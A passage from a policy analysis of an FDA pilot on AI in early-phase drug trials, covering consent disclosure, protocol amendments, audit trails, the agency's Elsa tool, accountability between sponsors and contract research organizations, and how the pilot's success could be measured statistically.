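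Both groups had AI advice, so the experiment measured how much bad advice hurt the physicians' performance and can't show whether they would have done better without AI advice. It also used diagnoses on paper, and a doctor might be more careful with a real patient's dose, or less careful after 39 good recommendations in a row. Better models won't necessarily solve the problem, because the rarer the errors are, the less practice a reviewer gets at spotting them.

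ACRO wants fixed escalation rules alongside human review. These rules are useful because software can enforce them, such as by blocking a trial from skipping an untested dose, even when the reviewer is tired.

### Disclosure in the protocol and the consent form

BIO asked whether and when sponsors should disclose AI use in the protocol (the study plan) and in the informed consent form, which participants sign before joining. Existing rules don't mention AI, but they already answer part of this question.

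Federal rules on experimental drugs require a Phase 1 protocol to describe the dosing plan, including the dose or the method of determining it. A model that sets doses is such a method, so it belongs in the protocol. The protocol also has to detail anything critical to safety, which would cover a model that determines who gets extra monitoring. Software that searches records for possible participants doesn't obviously fall under either requirement if staff check the matches. A workable test for including a tool is whether removing it would change what happens to a participant or how the sponsor judges the results.

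The consent rules require the form to explain the study's purpose, procedures and foreseeable risks, and to identify any experimental procedures. If the pilot is meant to test whether AI can choose doses well, AI dosing looks experimental. ACRO says consent forms should include "considerations for AI and Governance", but gives no sample wording. Consent forms are already long, and describing uses of AI such as scheduling software would make it harder to find risks such as liver damage. So the form should probably cover only AI that affects a participant's care or uses their data in a way they wouldn't expect, such as to train a vendor's product.

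A form might then say, "A computer program will suggest your dose, and a study doctor will check it before you receive it." That statement would be false if the doctor approved every suggestion in four seconds without looking at the chart. A sponsor that promises participants human review has to make sure it happens.

Vought's memo asks agencies that pilot their own AI to let people opt in or out where possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice. A participant could easily opt out of an AI search tool or chatbot. But in a dose-escalation trial, the model uses everyone's results to choose the next group's dose, so the only way to opt out may be to stay out of the trial. This makes it more important to explain the model before people enroll.

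*An AI pilot is only as good as the data pipeline underneath*, a response from the contract research firm Lindus Health, proposes making disclosure tailored to three audiences a condition of joining the pilot. An investigator who gets a safety alert would learn which data triggered it. A data monitoring committee would learn how well the model performs and how it is known to fail. A regulator would get the training data's documentation, the validation method, and the chain of responsibility from the model's output to the human decision. The proposal is sensible, but it doesn't include trial participants among the audiences.

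Disclosure doesn't correct improperly obtained consent. Sarah Moeller, an inspection consultant whom Schell quotes, points out that real-time reporting doesn't ensure that a trained, authorized person obtained each patient's consent in a language appropriate to the patient. The FDA would quickly receive a patient's results even if staff hadn't obtained consent properly.

### When a recommendation changes the protocol

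BIO also asked whether an AI recommendation about dosing or safety would trigger a protocol amendment, a formal change that the sponsor submits to the FDA. An institutional review board (IRB), the committee that protects a study's participants, must normally approve the change before it takes effect. In Phase 1, the rules require an amendment for a change that significantly affects participants' safety, whether a person or an AI suggested it.

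Take a trial whose protocol lists five doses up to 6 mg and says that a named model will choose among them.

| What happens | Is an amendment needed? |
|---|---|
| The model recommends moving from 3 mg to 5 mg | No, because the protocol already allows it |
| The model recommends 8 mg | Yes, before anyone receives it |
| A safety model's alert persuades the sponsor to add a weekly heart test | Yes, because the rules treat a new test meant to reduce a risk as a change |
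| An alert suggests that participants are in immediate danger | The sponsor can act at once, and then tell the FDA and the IRB |
| The vendor updates the model halfway through the trial | The rules don't say |

BIO's question most needs an answer for the last row. An update that only changes the color of a screen shouldn't need an amendment, but one that would change a recommendation from 3 mg to 5 mg changes the dosing method described in the protocol. The sponsor could run both versions on the trial's existing data and treat the update as an amendment if any recommended dose differs. That test would miss differences that appear only with new patients, so it is safer to submit every update that alters a dosing model's calculations.

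ACRO also asked the FDA to clarify how AI-supported outputs may appear in amendments and other submissions without causing confusion about a trial's endpoints or a drug's eventual label. For example, a sponsor might cite a model's estimate of tumor shrinkage to justify adding patients. The FDA would need to make clear that citing the estimate for this purpose doesn't make it an accepted measure of the drug's benefit.

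### Reproducible and auditable results

BIO asked how sponsors should keep AI-supported results reproducible and auditable. A result is auditable if an inspector can find out what happened, and reproducible if someone can run the model again and get the same output. A result can be auditable without being reproducible. For example, if a vendor retires a commercial language model in March, the sponsor's records may still show exactly what the model recommended in January, even though nobody can run it again.

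The FDA's rules on electronic records already require validated systems and time-stamped audit trails that preserve the original entry when someone corrects it. If a coordinator types a liver reading as 41 and later corrects it to 410, both numbers stay on file, but the data's audit trail doesn't necessarily show which one the model used. If the model used 41, anyone who reran it on the corrected database would get a different recommendation and might wrongly blame the model or the doctor.

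The sponsor therefore has to save the data as they stood at the time, along with the model's version, settings and output. ACRO asks for versioned datasets and model releases, and for logs of what people decided in response to the AI, so that human oversight "is itself auditable". Each go/no-go decision should be recorded when it is made, it says, with the evidence, the model's output, the reviewer's own assessment and the reasons for the decision.

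ACRO's list would also answer BIO's question about how to document AI-supported decisions in submissions. It would be excessive for a tool that sorts emails, but it would add little work for dose decisions, since a Phase 1 trial may have only five or ten of them. Reviewers who have to write down their reasons will also find it harder to approve everything within seconds.

### The FDA's own AI tools

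According to Al-Faruque, PhRMA noted that FDA statements had suggested the agency might use AI itself in the pilot, and asked the agency to say in advance how and when it would do so. PhRMA also wanted "symmetric expectations", under which the FDA's tools would have a documented credibility assessment and controls on changes, as appropriate, and a person would review their output before it influenced a regulatory decision.

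The FDA's main AI tool is Elsa, a language model that the agency launched for its staff in June 2025. Its original uses included summarizing side effects, reviewing protocols, comparing drug labels and choosing sites for inspection, according to Athni (2026) in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*. In December 2025 the FDA added optional agentic AI, which can plan and carry out a task in several steps. By then, more than 70% of staff were using Elsa, by the agency's count.

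The FDA released Elsa 4.0 on 6 May 2026, together with HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data sources and systems. Staff previously had to find documents and upload them to Elsa, but can now use Elsa to query the agency's data directly. At some point, the FDA also replaced Elsa's underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. In November 2026, the FDA was still describing its AI as tools to help employees.

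Elsa's errors became public within weeks of its launch. PharmExec's *Can AI Accelerate Clinical Review at FDA?* (2025) reports that anonymous FDA sources described Elsa "confidently hallucinating" studies that don't exist, and that Commissioner Marty Makary acknowledged the problem. These accounts concern early versions and don't include an error rate. Later versions may be much better, but the FDA hasn't published figures to show it.

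The FDA defends its use of AI by pointing to human review. According to RAPS (2025), the professional society behind Regulatory Focus, Elsa carries notices that it is not a "decision maker" and that users should verify its answers. The law firm Fox Rothschild describes the FDA's approach as "human in the lead", with experts verifying the inputs, the analysis and the use of the output. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who now works for the contract research firm Parexel, told PharmaVoice that she doesn't believe staff use Elsa for final decisions, but that the agency is still not open enough about how it uses AI.

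The FDA is short of staff to do the verification. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025, then partly reversed the cuts. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, found the agency still recovering in November 2026. Athni warns that errors could now spread through a review via the shared platform, and that checking and correcting them could take up the time the AI saves.

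Athni also worries that reviewers who rely on AI summaries will lose the skill to spot mistakes. Some evidence for this comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterward. The study wasn't randomized, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Reading a trial report is also a different skill from reading a video image.

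### Should the FDA meet its own standards?

The best argument for applying the same rules to the FDA and sponsors is that their mistakes can hurt the same people. Suppose an FDA reviewer asks Elsa to summarize the animal studies for a new drug, and the summary omits liver damage at the highest dose. If the reviewer doesn't open the original report, the trial may start at too high a dose. If the summary instead invents liver damage, the FDA may halt a safe trial. The sponsor will notice and object to that error, but is less likely to complain about an omission in its favor.

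Holding the FDA and sponsors to the same standards would also make the pilot's results easier to interpret. If the FDA reads signals with one version of an AI tool in March and another in June, a faster response in June may be unrelated to the sponsor's technology. The FDA's Elsa tool went from version 1.0 to 4.0 in eleven months. A sponsor that changed its dosing model that often during a trial would have to justify the changes.

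Federal policy already requires some safeguards. For high-impact AI, Vought's memo requires agencies to test the tool before use, complete an impact assessment that someone outside the development team reviews, monitor performance, train users and provide human oversight. AI counts as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects matters such as health and safety. An agency can exempt a small, short pilot of a new tool, but Elsa is unlikely to qualify because it is available to the whole FDA.

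The "principal basis" test leaves a large gap, however. A sponsor's model that only contributes to a serious decision can still be a medium risk and need evidence under the FDA's draft guidance, but an agency tool that only contributes may need none of the safeguards the memo requires. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* found that the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), classed two of its nearly 450 uses of AI as high-impact for 2025, neither of them at the FDA. HHS had presumed another 13 to be high-impact and then decided they weren't. A policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that the department seemed to be using the phrase "principal basis" as a workaround. The low count doesn't prove that, since much government AI is clerical, but the published reasons are too short for outsiders to check.

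There are reasonable arguments against holding the FDA's own AI to all the same rules as sponsors' AI. A sponsor's dosing tool can injure a participant the same day, whereas the FDA's output normally goes to a reviewer first and is often discussed with the sponsor. Assessing every internal use would also take time from the overstretched staff who are supposed to check the AI's work. And if the FDA publishes exactly how its assistant processes an application, companies could write applications to suit it. Fakhouri sees a benefit in that, because a sponsor could label its data so that both the reviewer and the assistant can interpret them. But a company could also use that knowledge to keep an unfavorable result out of the assistant's summary.

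PhRMA has an interest here because its members are the companies under review, but it asked for these controls only "as appropriate", which leaves room for a lighter version. For each AI tool that handles the pilot's data, the FDA could follow its own method of stating what the tool is for, rating the risk and testing more where the risk is higher. A few lines of documentation would be enough for a tool that finds old correspondence, but a tool that sets the order in which reviewers see safety signals would need a real test, because a signal at the bottom of the list may wait for days. The FDA should also tell participants which tools it is using and record any change of version. It could do all this without publishing details that would help a company manipulate the review.

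Someone at the FDA would have to lead this work. In 2025 the agency announced separate councils for its internal AI and for AI in the products it regulates, Mondaq reported. In July, PharmaVoice reported the departures of the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer.

### Trade secrets and shared lessons

The whole industry is supposed to learn from the pilot, but each participant has reasons to keep its findings private. Suppose a company finds that its dosing model recommends doses too high for people with weak kidneys. Other sponsors would benefit from knowing this, but publishing it could reveal how the company's drug leaves the body, how its model works and that it has had a setback, all of which would interest a competitor or an investor.

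In its notice, the FDA asks how to promote transparency while protecting proprietary information. PhRMA says companies need a clear answer before they will take part willingly, and BIO asked what protections would apply to proprietary data used with the AI. Federal law already stops the FDA from releasing trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and normally even from confirming that an unannounced IND exists. The main uncertainty is what a company would agree to share by joining. Another worry is what happens to data inside the agency. According to Athni, the FDA says its AI model doesn't train on data that companies submit.

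ACRO proposes several remedies, each of which protects something different:

- **Combined reports.** Each participant would report to the FDA, which would publish the results together without names. This works poorly in a small pilot. If only one participant is testing a gene therapy, everyone in the field will know whose result it is.
- **Model cards.** These would show how well a model performs without revealing its code or training data.
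- **Federated methods.** Each company would keep its data and run an agreed calculation on them, and only the result would leave the building. Companies can also train a shared model this way. The FDA would have to trust that each company ran the calculation correctly on all of its data.
- **Outside attestation.** An independent evaluator would examine a proprietary model and confirm that it meets standards set in advance. The evaluator's independence would depend partly on who pays.

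Duke-Margolis suggested public workshops and meetings where companies could share lessons before they compete. Workshops would suit general problems, such as hospitals recording the same test in different units, but a company is much less likely to disclose a dosing error involving its lead drug.

The simplest safeguard is to settle the terms before the pilot starts. The FDA could require each company to publish what its AI was for, how well it performed and how it failed, while letting the company keep the model's code, its training data and the drug's chemistry confidential. For the dosing error, the company might report that the model was trained on data from too few people with weak kidneys. Some companies would stay out of the pilot because of these terms, but if participants could decide afterward what to release, they would mostly report successes.

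### Sponsors, contractors and Lindus Health

Suppose a contractor's software delivers a blood result two days late. Without that result, a vendor's model recommends a higher dose, the doctor approves it, and the participant is injured. The existing rules assign some of the responsibility. The investigator is responsible for protecting the participants in their care. The sponsor is responsible for the trial, but can transfer duties in writing to a contract research organization (CRO), which then answers to the FDA for those duties. Any duty not transferred in writing stays with the sponsor. A software vendor that has taken on no such duties answers mainly to its customer under their contract.

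Lindus Health runs trials for other companies and is also developing its own treatments. It says it would be accountable as both sponsor and CRO for AI in live trials. Lindus is describing its own position, not proposing that every sponsor and contractor be jointly liable. In the example, a firm like Lindus testing its own drug would be its own contractor, so it couldn't blame another company for the late result. But it would also have to check its own trial work, which a separate sponsor would normally do.

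Lindus points out that the FDA's notice mentions sponsors, technology vendors, academics and patient groups, but not contract research organizations (CROs), which often collect the data and host the AI tools. It wants the pilot's rules to name CROs, to name firms with both roles separately, and to cover how data reach the model. Lindus argues that a "bolt-on" tool, which gets its data from a separate collection system, inherits that system's delays and errors, while an integrated system avoids some of them.

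That argument fits the example of the late blood result, but Lindus sells an integrated system, Citrus. Its request is also unclear. Lindus asks the FDA to admit only sponsors that govern data collection and AI together, then says that sponsors with bolt-on tools shouldn't be excluded, only analyzed as a separate group. The second version is better because the pilot could then test whether integration helps instead of assuming it does.

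ACRO agrees with Lindus that CROs belong in the pilot in their own right, but it places accountability with the sponsor. It calls the sponsor the "Clinical Fiduciary", which keeps responsibility for medical oversight and for decisions about the experimental drug. The advantage is that one party is clearly in charge. The arrangement also suits ACRO's members, who would gain a direct role in the pilot while their clients kept responsibility for the hardest decisions.

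ACRO's position is weak where sponsors are small. ACRO cites IQVIA Institute figures showing that emerging drug companies accounted for 68% of trial starts in 2025, and says that these companies rely heavily on CROs, including for access to AI. A company with 15 employees can accept responsibility for a dosing decision, but it may have nobody who can judge the CRO's model. If CROs join the pilot directly, they should therefore answer directly for the parts they run, while the sponsor would still decide on the dose. The written transfer of duties could list the CRO's parts: the data feed, the model's version, the logs and the deadline for reporting a fault.

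With real-time reporting, the FDA's systems could also spot a safety signal before the sponsor or the investigator does, and the sponsor might look negligent for having missed it. ACRO raised this problem although the FDA hadn't asked about it. It wants the agency to publish a signal-response protocol before the pilot starts, with a safe harbor for sponsors that act promptly and in good faith once the FDA notifies them.

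The protocol is needed, at the very least to establish who calls the hospital. The safe harbor needs a limit. It could reasonably protect a sponsor that received an ambiguous signal when the FDA did and took a day longer to understand it, but it shouldn't protect one that had switched off its own alerts or left them unread for a month, even if that sponsor acted quickly once the FDA called.

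## How the pilot's success could be measured

Without clear success criteria, the FDA could settle every question of responsibility and still not know whether the pilot had worked. According to Al-Faruque, BIO warned that unclear criteria and poorly defined performance metrics could also discourage sponsors from taking part. The FDA's notice sets no success criteria, but six of its seven evaluation headings cover things to measure.

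| What the FDA would measure | Headings in the notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The trial | Efficiency and speed; participant safety and data integrity | Time from the end of Phase 1 to the start of Phase 2 |
| The decision | Decision quality | Whether a go/no-go decision was sound and prompt |
| The model | AI system performance; trustworthiness | Accuracy at different sites and in different patients |
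| People's trust | Qualitative outcomes | Whether investigators, participants and regulators trust the tool |

The seventh heading, comparative evaluation, asks what the FDA should compare the results with.

A good result in one row doesn't guarantee a good result in the others. A model may predict severe side effects accurately, but doses won't change if investigators ignore it. Or investigators may use it to choose better doses, but the trial may still take as long as before because hospitals are slow to sign contracts. If the FDA measured only the model's accuracy, it could call the pilot a success even if no trial had improved.

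### What each metric would reward

Duke-Margolis asked the FDA to use several core metrics consistently across the pilot, such as trial efficiency, transition time, the quality and timeliness of decisions, and the validity of the AI system. Measuring transition time would test the FDA's claim that real-time trials could nearly eliminate the pause between phases.

Without consistent definitions, two sponsors' results for the same work could differ by months if one starts timing at the last trial participant's last visit and the other at the final report. ACRO suggests that each pilot participant choose one main interval in advance, for example from the planned completion of Phase 1 to the first visit that prepares a site for Phase 2. It argues against universal metrics for the models, since a patient search tool and a dosing model fail in different ways. The FDA could follow both suggestions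 by using common definitions for the trials and separate ones for each kind of model.

Any of the proposed metrics would reward something undesirable if sponsors pursued it alone.

| Metric | What it would reward if pursued alone |
|---|---|
| Enrollment speed | Recruiting the easiest patients at sites that were already fast |
| Transition time | Starting Phase 2 before slow side effects appear |
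| Speed of decisions | Deciding before the important results arrive |
| Fewer late-stage failures | Dropping every doubtful drug, including some good ones |
| Agreement with the usual process | Copying existing habits, mistakes included |
| Model accuracy | Testing on easy cases, or building an accurate tool that nobody uses |
| Share of alerts that are true | Sending alerts only when the harm is already obvious |
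| Data completeness | Collecting data that nobody needs |
| Trust scores in surveys | Making the tool pleasant to use |

The Milken Institute raised a problem with using enrollment speed as a measure of success. It says that ordinary entry criteria exclude as many as 70 to 90% of patients with the condition under study. A tool that filled trials faster from the remaining patients wouldn't make the results apply to more people. The institute therefore wants enrollment speed reported by type of site, along with how closely participants resemble the people who have the disease. It also cites research showing that about 30% of trial procedures aren't essential to the main questions, so it would measure what share of the data has a documented use, as well as how complete the data are.

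CRIO, which sells data-capture software to research sites, would rather measure what people do than ask whether they trust the AI. It argues that what people say they believe about AI rarely matches their behavior. Its suggested measures include how often users override the AI, whether those overrides were correct, and whether sites keep using the tool after the pilot. CRIO has an interest in this approach because platforms like its own would supply the logs, but its argument holds regardless of who keeps them.

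The simplest protection is to pair metrics that tend to trade off against each other, such as how quickly decisions are made and how many are later reversed. The FDA should also name one main measure for each trial in advance. If the pilot had no effect and the FDA tested 20 unrelated measures at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be 64%. Looking at the data repeatedly creates a similar problem.

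### Agreement between AI and the usual process

The FDA asks how to assess whether AI-supported and traditional decisions agree. Suppose a sponsor compares the two approaches on 100 go/no-go decisions. Each approach results in "go" 85 times, and they agree on 90 of the decisions.

| | Usual process: go | Usual process: no-go |
|---|---|---|
| **AI: go** | 80 | 5 |
| **AI: no-go** | 5 | 10 |

Agreement of 90% sounds high, but two processes that each said "go" 85% of the time at random would often agree too. Both would say "go" in 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%, of cases and "no-go" in 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%, for a total of 74.5%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that could have occurred:

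(0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. A tool that always output "go" would agree with the usual process 85% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

Even a high kappa wouldn't show that the decisions were right, because the AI and the sponsor's team may make the same mistakes, particularly if the model was trained on the sponsor's past decisions. If they always agreed, the AI could save time but couldn't improve a decision.

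The useful cases are therefore the ten disagreements. If the sponsor follows its usual process, it will drop the five drugs that only the AI favored and never learn whether they would have worked. It will continue with the five that the AI would have stopped, but their results will be hard to interpret. By the FDA's rough figures, only a third of drugs get through Phase 2, so even if the AI had picked these five at random, three or four would probably fail, and there is about a 13% chance that all five would.

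A small pilot would have far fewer than 100 such decisions. If there were ten, with agreement on nine, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 56% to nearly 100%.

ACRO suggests testing the AI on past cases without showing either side the other's answer, with a procedure agreed beforehand for settling disagreements. Lindus Health's *An AI pilot is only as good as the data pipeline* proposes a parallel run. The tool would record its conclusions at set points during a live trial, nobody would act on them, and the sponsor would compare them with the final results. This is a fairer test of a prediction because the tool makes it before the answer exists, but the test can't finish before the trial does. It would show whether an early reading of the trial matched the later one, though not whether a drug the sponsor dropped deserved another chance.

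### How many safety alerts are true

As a second example, suppose an AI tool issues safety alerts in a trial with 40 participants, checking each of them once a week for 25 weeks for early signs of liver damage. That makes 1,000 checks, and damage is beginning in 2% of them. The tool flags 90% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly gives no alert in 95% of the others (its specificity).

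| | Damage beginning | No damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alert | 2 | 931 | 933 |

Only 18 of the 67 alerts (27%) are true. This share is the positive predictive value, which both ACRO and Lindus Health want the pilot to report.

Whether 27% is acceptable depends on who has to read the alerts. For the trial's own doctors, 67 alerts over 25 weeks is fewer than three a week, which is little work for catching 18 cases of liver damage. If 100 such trials sent their alerts to the FDA, its reviewers would get about 270 a week, nearly 200 of them false. ACRO therefore also wants to count alerts relative to the time participants spend at risk.

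The positive predictive value depends on the event rate as well as the tool. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be 67% if damage were beginning in 10% of checks and 8% if it were beginning in 0.5%. A vendor whose tool ran in a trial of a more toxic drug would look better for that reason alone. A vendor could also raise the figure by making the tool less sensitive. A version that caught only 12 of the 20 cases but raised just five false alarms would have a positive predictive value of 71%, but would miss eight people instead of two. The pilot therefore also has to report missed events, and someone has to search the full records for them after the trial because the tool raised no alert.

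Lindus Health would measure the model's delays separately from delays in entering the data. It says sites are commonly expected to enter data within 24 to 48 hours of a visit, but that actual times vary a lot and sponsors rarely report them. If a site takes 48 hours and the model sends an alert two hours later, a model twice as fast would cut the total only from 50 hours to 49. Without separate figures, a sponsor might pay for a better model when it needs another data coordinator.

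Lindus Health also says that AI tools don't reduce side effects, though they may improve how side effects are detected and responded to. A count of side effects could therefore mislead the FDA. If a tool finds mild cases that staff used to miss, the recorded rate will go up even though nobody is worse off.

### Ten trials against ten

The third illustration is about the size of the pilot. Suppose the FDA compares ten pilot trials with ten others on transition time, which has a standard deviation of four months. That means roughly two-thirds of trials fall within four months of the average. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is

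4 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 1.8 months.

The pilot would have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level only if that difference were about 2.8 standard errors, or five months. If the usual pause were six months, AI would have to remove nearly all of it for the pilot to reliably show an effect.

| Real saving | Trials needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 months | 10 |
| 3 months | 28 |
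| 2 months | 63 |
| 1 month | 251 |

Saving two months would matter a great deal to a small company, but comparing ten trials that use AI with ten that don't would detect that saving only about 20% of the time. With so few trials, a difference has to reach 3.5 months to be statistically significant, so any result that passed would exaggerate a two-month saving. A disappointing result from a small pilot therefore wouldn't prove that AI had failed, and if the pilot did find a large saving, a larger study would probably find a smaller one.

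The FDA could get more information by measuring things that happen many times in each trial, such as the time staff take to screen a patient or resolve a query about the data. Ten trials might provide 2,000 screenings, but these would provide less information than 2,000 independent results because all the screenings at one hospital depend on the same staff and software. Results for subgroups will be weaker still, and ACRO wants participants to plan those measurements in advance but treat the findings as ideas for later research.

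### Historical controls, concurrent trials and simulation

All of these figures need a comparator, and the FDA's notice names three possibilities.

Using past trials as historical controls is easy because the data already exist, but it mixes the effect of the AI with the effects of anything else that has changed since then. CRIO reports that a customer, Benchmark Research, had 40% fewer protocol deviations after nine sites adopted its electronic data-capture system, without AI. Had the sites installed an AI tool in the same month, anyone comparing the results with past trials would have attributed the whole improvement to the AI. Policy changes could also distort the comparison. ACRO's letter supports an FDA proposal for a new notification pathway as an alternative to the IND, and this pathway could let early trials start sooner with or without AI. Such changes will often make the pilot look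 more successful than it is, though a shortage of FDA reviewers could make it look less successful.

Concurrent trials without AI run under the same rules and conditions as the pilot, which removes that problem. But they may be hard to find, since ACRO says its members already use AI at every step of clinical research. If the comparison trials include unreported use of similar tools, the pilot's AI will look less useful than it is. The sponsors may also differ, which usually biases the result in the AI's favor.

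Researchers can simulate the same trial thousands of times with and without a tool, and they know the right answer because they set it in the simulation. This suits dosing, where testing a bad rule on people would be unethical. But the results depend on the simulation's assumptions. If every simulated blood test arrives on time and every simulated doctor reads every alert, the tool will look better than it would in a hospital. ACRO accepts simulations and digital twins as additional evidence but not as a substitute for evidence from patients, and Unlearn accepts a similar limit for its own twins.

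ACRO would test each tool mainly against a performance threshold set in advance, then against the trial's own earlier results, and last against matched concurrent trials or simulations. This order is sensible for deciding whether a tool is safe to use, but it is less suitable for judging the pilot, because a model can pass its threshold without making the trial faster or the decision better. The FDA already has a method for testing whether a model does its job, but it lacks evidence on whether a model that does its job brings those benefits.

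For some tools, the best comparison is within a single trial. In a stepped-wedge design, which ACRO mentions, every site gets the tool, but at different times. Two of six hospitals might start using an AI search tool in month 1, two more in month 3 and the last two in month 5. If the order is random, the FDA can compare hospitals with and without the tool in the same month, under the same sponsor and study plan. This wouldn't work for a dosing model, because a dose-escalation trial makes one decision for all its sites. Many Phase 1 trials also have too few sites for this design.

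### Why sponsors who volunteer may differ

Companies that volunteer for an AI pilot probably have better data systems, more staff who understand AI and more confidence dealing with the FDA. Each of these could shorten a trial even without AI. Suppose well-equipped sponsors take eight months to get from Phase 1 to Phase 2 and others take twelve, and AI makes no difference to either. If eight of the ten pilot sponsors are well equipped but only three of the ten comparison sponsors are, the averages will be 8.8 and 10.8 months, and AI will appear to save two months.

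Sponsors also choose which trial to enter. A company with five early-phase trials is more likely to enter the one with a cooperative hospital and a well-understood drug than the one that is already behind schedule. Sponsors in the pilot may also get extra meetings and quicker answers from the FDA, which could speed up their trials whatever software they use.

Comparing each sponsor with its own past trials, or only with similar sponsors, would remove part of this bias, but a lottery would remove more. If 20 suitable trials applied and the FDA admitted ten at random, the other ten would be a fair comparison because their sponsors had volunteered too. ACRO's proposal to admit participants in successive groups would make a lottery easier to accept, because trials that weren't selected could join the next group. But some sponsors would use their AI tools anyway while they waited, and the FDA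 could not choose the trials it would learn most from.

Even a fair comparison among volunteers wouldn't show what would happen outside that group. The Milken Institute warns that a pilot limited to large companies and academic hospitals may produce impressive results that don't transfer. CRIO raises the same concern about admitting only companies that already use AI in sophisticated ways. A lottery among such companies wouldn't resolve these concerns.

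### What three to six months can show

The notice does not specify the pilot's length, but Duke-Margolis responded to a proposed timeline of three to six months. It considered this short for collecting the kinds of information regulators want and said it would be a significant obstacle to meaningful results. At its industry day in May, the FDA suggested that sponsors could adapt ongoing projects to fit this timeline. Duke-Margolis replied that sponsors would need to know which parts of their current projects the FDA considers most adaptable.

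Using ongoing trials would save the months it takes to open sites and write a study plan, and the part of each trial before the AI was added would provide a baseline. In a dose-escalation trial, however, later participants get higher doses, so side effects would probably increase after a safety tool was added halfway through. A before-and-after comparison could then make it look as if the tool had caused the increase. Sponsors would also know how a trial was going before they offered it. The easiest additions would be tools that don't change anyone's treatment, such as data checks or a safety model running silently alongside the usual review. Changing a trial's dosing method halfway through would be much harder because it would normally require amending the protocol.

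| Visible within three to six months | Visible only in some trials | Not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Time from data entry to alert | Transition time, if Phase 1 ends early in the pilot | Whether the chosen dose works in Phase 2 |
| False alerts and staff workload | Enrollment, if recruitment is under way | Side effects that take a year to appear |
| Missing or incorrect data | Model drift, if patients or doses change | Fewer failures in Phase 3 |
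| How often staff override the AI | Trust, if staff use the tool regularly | Whether sites keep the tool after the pilot |

Trust is in the middle column because of CRIO's experience with its own AI tool for building studies. CRIO found that users needed weeks to months of regular use to judge how far to trust the tool, so a survey in the second week would have substantially understated their eventual trust. CRIO doesn't discuss the opposite possibility, that users might trust a tool at first and discover its errors later.

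The pilot cannot come close to measuring an effect on late-stage failures, because the later phases can take years and only about two of ten drugs in Phase 1 pilot trials would reach Phase 3. Even if better early decisions raised the Phase 3 success rate from 28% to 40%, a very large improvement, detecting the change reliably would take about 240 Phase 3 drugs in each group, and so more than 1,000 per group at the start of Phase 1. The pilot also cannot test the FDA's prediction, reported by Bloomberg Law, of large time savings.

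ACRO would instead use earlier indicators, such as consistent dose selection, agreement between early signals and later findings, and fewer avoidable changes to the protocol. These are practical but imperfect, because a sponsor can consistently choose the wrong dose, and early signals can't be compared with later findings until those findings exist.

ACRO's letter recommends a program of 18 to 36 months, with an initial period of about 12 months. The program would include evaluations of three to six months, and the FDA would keep their results separate from its conclusions about the whole program. The FDA could then report on data quality in the first six months without implying that it had learned anything about drug failures. ACRO also wants the interim reports to cover failures as well as successes.

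The case for a short pilot is that companies can't wait long for an answer. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Complex Trial Design Pilot May Change 'Ambitious' Timelines* describes an earlier FDA program that allowed eight months for sponsors to gain acceptance and hold two meetings about an innovative trial design. Some people worried that this was too long for companies' product plans, while the agency said it might need more time. A pilot lasting three to six months would have to move much faster and also collect results.

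### Which decisions benefit from speed

Duke-Margolis asked the FDA to clarify how the benefits of AI compare with the risks, and cautioned that not every decision benefits from speed. ACRO similarly wrote of go/no-go decisions that "a faster decision that proves wrong is not an improvement."

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary, whom Eglovitch quotes, said that medicine had come to accept 10 to 12 years for a new drug to reach the market, and that patients were getting drugs later than they could. If a drug works, a shorter wait helps everyone who needs it. But most drugs that enter Phase 1 never reach the market, and for those it is more useful to stop early. Doing so spares participants and saves money, provided the decision to stop is right.

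Whether a sponsor should wait for more data depends on what it would learn. In an invented example, a sponsor can start a $20 million Phase 2 trial now or wait two months for more follow-up, which would cost it $1 million. If the extra results would cut the chance of backing a useless drug from 30% to 20%, waiting would save an average of $2 million (10% of $20 million), so the sponsor should wait. If they would cut the chance only to 28%, waiting would save an average of $400,000, so the sponsor should start now. This calculation leaves out the people who would take a useless drug in Phase 2, and sparing them is a further reason to wait.

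Nobody learns anything from a two-month delay while a file sits in someone's inbox. Tobolowsky and Valentine distinguish this kind of delay from data cleaning and meetings with the FDA, and call the time experts spend interpreting results with the agency "time well spent". AI might shorten some of the cleaning without losing anything, but a pilot that counted every day before a decision as waste would reward sponsors for skipping this work.

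Faster reporting may also add little in trials that are already closely monitored. Clinical Leader's *The Sponsor Consensus* summarizes Paradigm Health's analysis of all 20 comments that trial sponsors filed. Every sponsor supported real-time review, but the analysis lists small, closely monitored first-in-human studies among those where it offers less value. Paradigm supplies the technology, so it had no commercial reason to play down the benefits. Janet Woodcock, the former head of the FDA's drug center, told Potter that investigators, almost always doctors, already oversee safety where participants receive care. If the FDA fills the pilot with first-in-human studies, it may find little benefit from faster reporting and wrongly conclude that larger trials wouldn't benefit either.

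One of ACRO's measures is the time from when the data become available to the decision, so it doesn't reward cutting follow-up short. If a sponsor planned eight weeks of follow-up and then took five weeks to decide, AI could improve the score by shortening the five weeks, but not by cutting the follow-up to four.

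## Alignment with other regulators

Many drug trials run in several countries, so a sponsor that has satisfied the FDA about an AI tool may have to explain it again to other regulators. Al-Faruque reports that BIO asked the FDA to consider global regulatory alignment as the project moves forward. The opening of his article suggests that several groups made this request, but he names only BIO and describes its request in a single clause.

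### What alignment could mean

BIO's request could refer to any of these:

- **Shared principles.** Regulators agree on general aims, such as testing a model more thoroughly when an error would do more harm.
- **Shared definitions and documents.** Regulators use the same terms and take the same report, but each makes its own decision.
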